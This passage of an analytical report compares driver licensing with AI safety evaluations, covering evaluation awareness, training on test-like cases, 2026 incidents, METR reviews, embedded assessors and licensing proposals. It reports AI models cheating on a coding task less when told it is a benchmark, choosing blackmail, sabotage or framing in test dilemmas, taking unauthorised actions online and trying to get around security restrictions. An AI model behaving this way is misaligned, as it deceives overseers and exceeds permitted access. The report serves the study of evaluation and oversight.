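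The first measure shows whether the model can recognise a test, not whether it considers the possibility during the task. The researchers asked a separate copy of the model, which often relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved homework or users trying out the model's abilities.

All three rates in OpenAI's simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This may be the method's biggest advantage, since its forecasts should be less distorted by a model changing its behaviour to pass a test.

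A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. To detect this, Anthropic uses tools that read signs of what a model is representing internally. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seemed to affect a choice the model made. The forum writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the Mythos 5.2 system card:

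| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The main complaint in cheema's article is that the card gives little information about how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. This matters because a model might behave better to pass the test, which would make it look safer than it is, or it might treat the scenario as fiction and behave worse. Kutasov and colleagues think something like the latter happened in the blackmail test, where Claude seemed to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story.

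A small experiment suggests that awareness of being tested can make a model look safer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another forum writer, peralice (2026), gave models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, a version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

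If a model always recognised tests and never suspected real work of being a test, a difference like Fable 5.2's would make it cheat about five times as often in use as in testing. But peralice calls the findings very tentative, and these figures come from a single task. The added line could also have reminded the model to behave well. Anthropic could settle much of this by running its tests with and without such clues and publishing both results.

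Training may make models more likely to recognise that they are being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an OpenAI training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a later one. OpenAI says this awareness has already affected the results of some behavioural evaluations.

### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also make a test less informative by training a model on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with three fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 initially did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with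 almost three times as much training text.

Training on cases like the test greatly improved the model's results on it, but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situation. Kutasov and colleagues call the approach risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

The researchers also wrote training conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These were much less like the test, in which the AI faces the dilemma itself and has to act. Yet training on them improved the test result just as much with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on an audit. A good score is therefore more convincing when the developer has not trained on anything that resembles the test.

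Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this. The Dutch hazard training similarly improved exam results but not safety.

The comparison is incomplete, though, because the audits are also tests. In a separate study of automated safety research, Anthropic describes its audits as "only proxies" for misbehaviour in the real world. The problem is worse for outsiders, who usually don't know what a company trained on. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the tests.

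### The 2026 incidents and METR's review

Evaluations can reveal a problem without predicting how often it will happen. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside company had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the models internet access. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

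Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), earlier system cards had described both faults. That counts somewhat in favour of the evaluations, but system cards describe many faults, so some would match later incidents even if the evaluations were bad at finding the important ones. The incidents also happened during testing, with the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off, so they don't quite show how the models behave in ordinary use.

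Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a driverless car company's safety case. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment had gone unnoticed. Test results support several of these claims. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

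METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

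The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change. Because Anthropic had this power, the review's criticism is more credible than praise would have been.

If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion will no longer hold as they improve. A second review suggests that this may happen soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used much more private information and again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up such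 research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

Researchers cannot check these judgements the way they would check a road test, because the catastrophe in question has not happened. The lack of a catastrophe so far is consistent with a very low risk, but also with a risk that most people would find unacceptable. If each of ten model releases had carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 60% chance that none occurred.

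## Which lessons from driver licensing apply to AI evaluations, and which do not?

Most of the lessons about how to use a test carry over from drivers to AI systems. Evaluators should check scores against later outcomes, report how consistent the scores are, and expect systems to behave better when observed. Developers should also limit what a system can do while evidence builds up. But a country can tolerate a driving exam that predicts safety poorly, because each new driver can do only limited harm and police records show much of what went wrong. Every copy of an AI model shares its flaws, so the harm is not limited in the same way, and no register of AI harms is comparable to crash records.

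### Checking scores against later behaviour

The need to check test results against real-world outcomes applies at least as strongly to AI. Driving authorities examined people for decades before researchers linked exam results to crashes. AI developers can make this check much sooner because they often have records of both the tests and real-world use, as OpenAI did with its forecasts from simulated conversations.

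Outsiders are also beginning to check AI evaluations. Transluce, a research organisation, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. If they compare those evaluations only with other tests, they won't learn how well the evaluations predict behaviour in use.

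The small number of models is a bigger obstacle. Walshe and colleagues followed 136,643 licence applicants in Ohio, but a researcher testing whether models with better scores behave better in use may have only four or five models to compare. A useless test would rank four models correctly once in 24 tries on average, so even a perfect ranking would be only modest evidence that the test works. Researchers can get more data by comparing many kinds of misbehaviour within each model, as OpenAI did, but a single flaw in the method could distort all those comparisons.

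### Reliability and observation

Reliability matters for AI evaluations too, and it is much easier to measure. Baughan and Sexton had to recruit 366 learners to find out how often two British road tests agreed. An AI evaluator can run the same scenario on the same model a thousand times. If the model misbehaves in 1% of attempts, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will miss the problem, while 1,000 runs would almost certainly reveal it.

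Repeating a test under the same rules does not reveal how much the result depends on those rules. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on METR's decisions about what to look for and how to score it. A second evaluator would need to score the tasks separately to reveal this, much as a second examiner sometimes rides along on British driving tests to check the marking. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

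AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. But evaluators can measure this effect by adding or removing clues that the model is being tested, whereas a driving examiner can't hide the test from the candidate.

### What 10,000 clean trials would show

Passing a test predicts real-world safety even less well for AI models than for drivers, because people use a popular model so often. If a model never fails in 10,000 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the 3/n rule from driverless cars. With 100 million uses a day, the public would match the number of trials in about nine seconds, and the model could fail as many as 30,000 times a day.

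| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But if it were 1 in 100,000, the model would have a 90% chance of passing all 10,000 trials and would then fail about 1,000 times a day across 100 million replies. That would be a minor problem if the failures were rude replies, but a serious one if they were deleted databases.

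Even the limit of 30,000 holds only if the trials are like a random sample of real use. Suppose that 1% of real uses are long tasks in which the model works alone for hours, and that the evaluators tested only short ones. If the model fails in 1% of the long tasks, there will be 10,000 failures a day that the trials could not have revealed. Another million short trials would lower the calculated limit but not the number of these failures.

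The evaluators may also have less evidence than the number of trials suggests. If they ran 100 scenarios 100 times each, they learned a lot about those scenarios but little about others. If the failure depends on the scenario, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 10,000, and up to 3% of scenarios could still trigger the failure. The model's failure rate in use could also exceed the limit, however many trials they run, if it recognises the trials as tests and behaves better in them.

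### What makes AI easier to test

Driving examiners rarely see an emergency, but AI evaluators can test a system in thousands of simulated emergencies without hurting anyone. They can also change one detail at a time to see which details affect the system's response.

Corrections also spread faster among AI models than among drivers. If a developer controls the copies of a model, it can fix a fault by replacing the version that everyone uses, whereas each teenager has to learn separately to slow down before a bend.

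### What makes AI harder to judge

Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, which makes a mistaken pass more dangerous for a model than for a driver. If a licensing exam wrongly passes 1% of a million drivers, the country gets about 10,000 dangerous drivers. That number hardly varies from year to year, so insurers and hospitals can plan for it. If an evaluation has a 1% chance of wrongly passing an AI model with a million copies, there will usually be no dangerous copies, but occasionally there will be a million. The average is the same, but a society that can cope with 10,000 dangerous drivers may not be able to cope with a million dangerous copies at once.

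Models also change too quickly for the long follow-up that driving research depends on. Gebers followed California drivers for three years after looking at their records, whereas OpenAI released the four models in its forecasting study within about seven months. By the time anyone had three years of data on a model, most people would probably be using another one. Developers can still check whether a testing method works from one model to the next, but it could fail on any new model.

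People can change how they use a system without changing its software. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a self-driving delivery truck built to travel between a few depots. If its owner sends the same truck to any address in a city, it meets a much wider range of situations, and they argue that regulators should evaluate it again. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that a company connects to its email or payment system. A human driver's licence covers new roads because people can usually apply what they know elsewhere, but that assumption is much less secure for software.

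An exam just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, cites an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face. It argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Learner drivers also use the road before their exam, but a supervisor sits beside them.

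Driver licensing differs most clearly from AI evaluation in its records of harm. Police crash records are incomplete, but AI has nothing close to them. A crash leaves a damaged car at a known place and time, whereas someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot may never learn that it was bad. Governments could require companies to report some incidents, as the United States does for crashes involving driverless cars. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. A hotline could help in a crisis, but it would not produce a count of harms that researchers could compare with test results.

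The worst outcomes from AI may have no precedent. Researchers cannot check how well an evaluation predicts them by counting past cases in which a model helped to build a biological weapon or escaped human control. They would have to rely on less serious events, as driving researchers do when they use near crashes and hard braking to study dangerous driving. But driving researchers can also check whether those events predict real crashes. Nobody knows whether small unauthorised actions by an AI system predict catastrophic ones.

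### Limited release and restricted permissions

Graduated licensing reduces crashes mainly by keeping new drivers out of risky situations. Restrictions on AI systems can work the same way, even if nobody can tell in advance which systems are dangerous. However, Sivak and Schoettle, who proposed a licence test for self-driving cars, concluded that the cars would not benefit from graduated licensing as people do, according to the Cars.com article *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?*. Practice may not improve a car the way it improves a teenager, but keeping the car out of risky situations would still prevent crashes.

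Suppose the model with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 first goes to a small group who together use it 10,000 times a day. It would fail about three times a day, instead of 30,000 times a day after full release, and someone would probably notice within a week. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses would also have a 75% chance of occurring at least once during two weeks of limited release. A failure that happens once in 10 million uses would have only a 1.4% chance of occurring in that time, but would happen ten times a day after full release.

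*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a case that followed this pattern. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. They saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed, including attempts to get around security restrictions. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole task, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable.

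OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks. The episode is good evidence that a limited release can find problems that tests miss. The evidence that the safeguards work is weaker, because a replayed model may not repeat what it did before and OpenAI gave no failure rates. OpenAI also found that better results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use, which suggests that tests based on real incidents have some predictive validity.

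Developers can also restrict what a system may do. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that an AI agent start by only observing, then gain freedom separately for each skill. Moving up a level requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded approval, but the system automatically moves the agent back down if its work gets worse. Making demotion easier than promotion makes sense when wrongly trusting an agent does more harm than wrongly holding it back. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes a similar progression in medicine. The AI first checks the output of a fixed, rule-based program against the patient's details and flags suspicious cases. Later, it takes a direct role in a few defined tasks under supervision. Both schemes would reduce the harm from a poor test, but they still need a way to measure quality at each level.

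For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of AI capabilities, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls this an experiment and a first small step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

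The 14-day wait is fixed in length, like Ohio's six-month learner's permit. But a learner practises during those months and then has to pass an exam. Two weeks will help only if Anthropic uses them to look for problems and would extend the wait if it found any. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Anthropic's offer to slowing to 85. If the danger is as close as he thinks, he is right that 14 days is far too little, but no evaluation has shown how close it is.

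### Examiners inside the companies

AI companies have also begun to let outside assessors work inside their organizations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

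Those redactions can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, reasoning that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. But it also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which readers cannot judge for themselves. Driving research has benefited from open disagreement about how to interpret evidence, as when Peck reanalysed the DeKalb County trial decades later.

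OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team may publicly describe the limits on its work.

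Critics say these limits are too tight. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

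A British driving examiner works for a government agency, marks to a published standard, and doesn't need the candidate's permission to record a fault. Assessors at AI companies have none of these advantages yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. An assessor who depends on a company for access or money has a reason to be lenient, as does a driving school that tests its own customers. Governments could have a second team repeat some of the assessments, as South Carolina does with road tests.

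### Should AI systems need a licence?

Some researchers want AI systems to take something like a driving exam. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for driverless vehicles, has developed a two-part version, described in an opinion article in The Hill. One part has roughly 50 tests of competence on the road, and the other puts the software in a varied set of very dangerous situations. Testing several commercial systems on the first part revealed faults that their developers needed to fix, which is a benefit even if the scores turn out not to predict crashes. Henry Liu, who supports such tests, told Fortune that companies would face less resistance from cities if their cars had passed one.

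Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) also argue mainly from public trust. In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, they suggest that familiar routines like driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists. They may well be right, but a test can be popular without improving safety. People liked Britain's redesigned road test and found it realistic, although it made no detectable difference to collisions. A test that makes people trust an AI system without showing that it is safe could do harm, because people would use the system more and check its work less.

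The case for a licence is stronger when the licence requires more than an exam. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* outlines a scheme for medical AI modelled on the licensing of doctors. Each system would be retested every year on updated tests, a board would review its performance with patients, and each hospital could decide which tasks to allow and withdraw permission if quality fell. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a separate licence for each high-risk use, which would suit systems whose risk depends on where people use them. Each licence would come with a certificate that regulators and insurers could check by computer.

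Other proposals would license companies. In 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced language models to get a government licence, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). Applicants would have to test their models before release, disclose incidents afterwards and allow independent audits. The campaign group ControlAI would also license large data centres and developers who build applications on a licensed model. These plans have little in common with a road test, but they would produce some of the outcome data that evaluations now lack.

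London and Danks reject driver licensing as a model for self-driving cars. They argue that licensing human drivers relies on the assumption that someone who knows the rules and completes a simple course can handle real roads. Self-driving cars also have to recognise what kind of situation they are in, and nobody can list all the situations in advance. London and Danks prefer a system like the one for approving new drugs. Developers would start with simulations and controlled tests, move to closely monitored use on real roads, and gain wider approval as evidence accumulates. They would not accept two million accident-free miles as strong evidence without knowing where and in what conditions the car had driven them.

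Their objection applies even more to general-purpose AI, since people can ask a chatbot for almost anything. But the drug model has a weakness here too, because a drug trial measures the effects of a fixed substance on a defined illness, while a language model has thousands of uses and its developer may replace it before a long trial ends. Staged approval may work better for narrow systems, such as one that reads X-rays, than for a general chatbot.

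An article from Brookings, an American think tank, raises a different objection, that licences protect established companies from competition. Driving tests don't raise this problem, because one person's licence doesn't make it harder for someone else to get one. Amodei's outline for legislation is open to a similar objection, since a large company can pay for risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. Applying the rules only to the most capable systems would spare most small firms, but according to the Brookings article, licences are especially inadequate if they cover only the largest developers.
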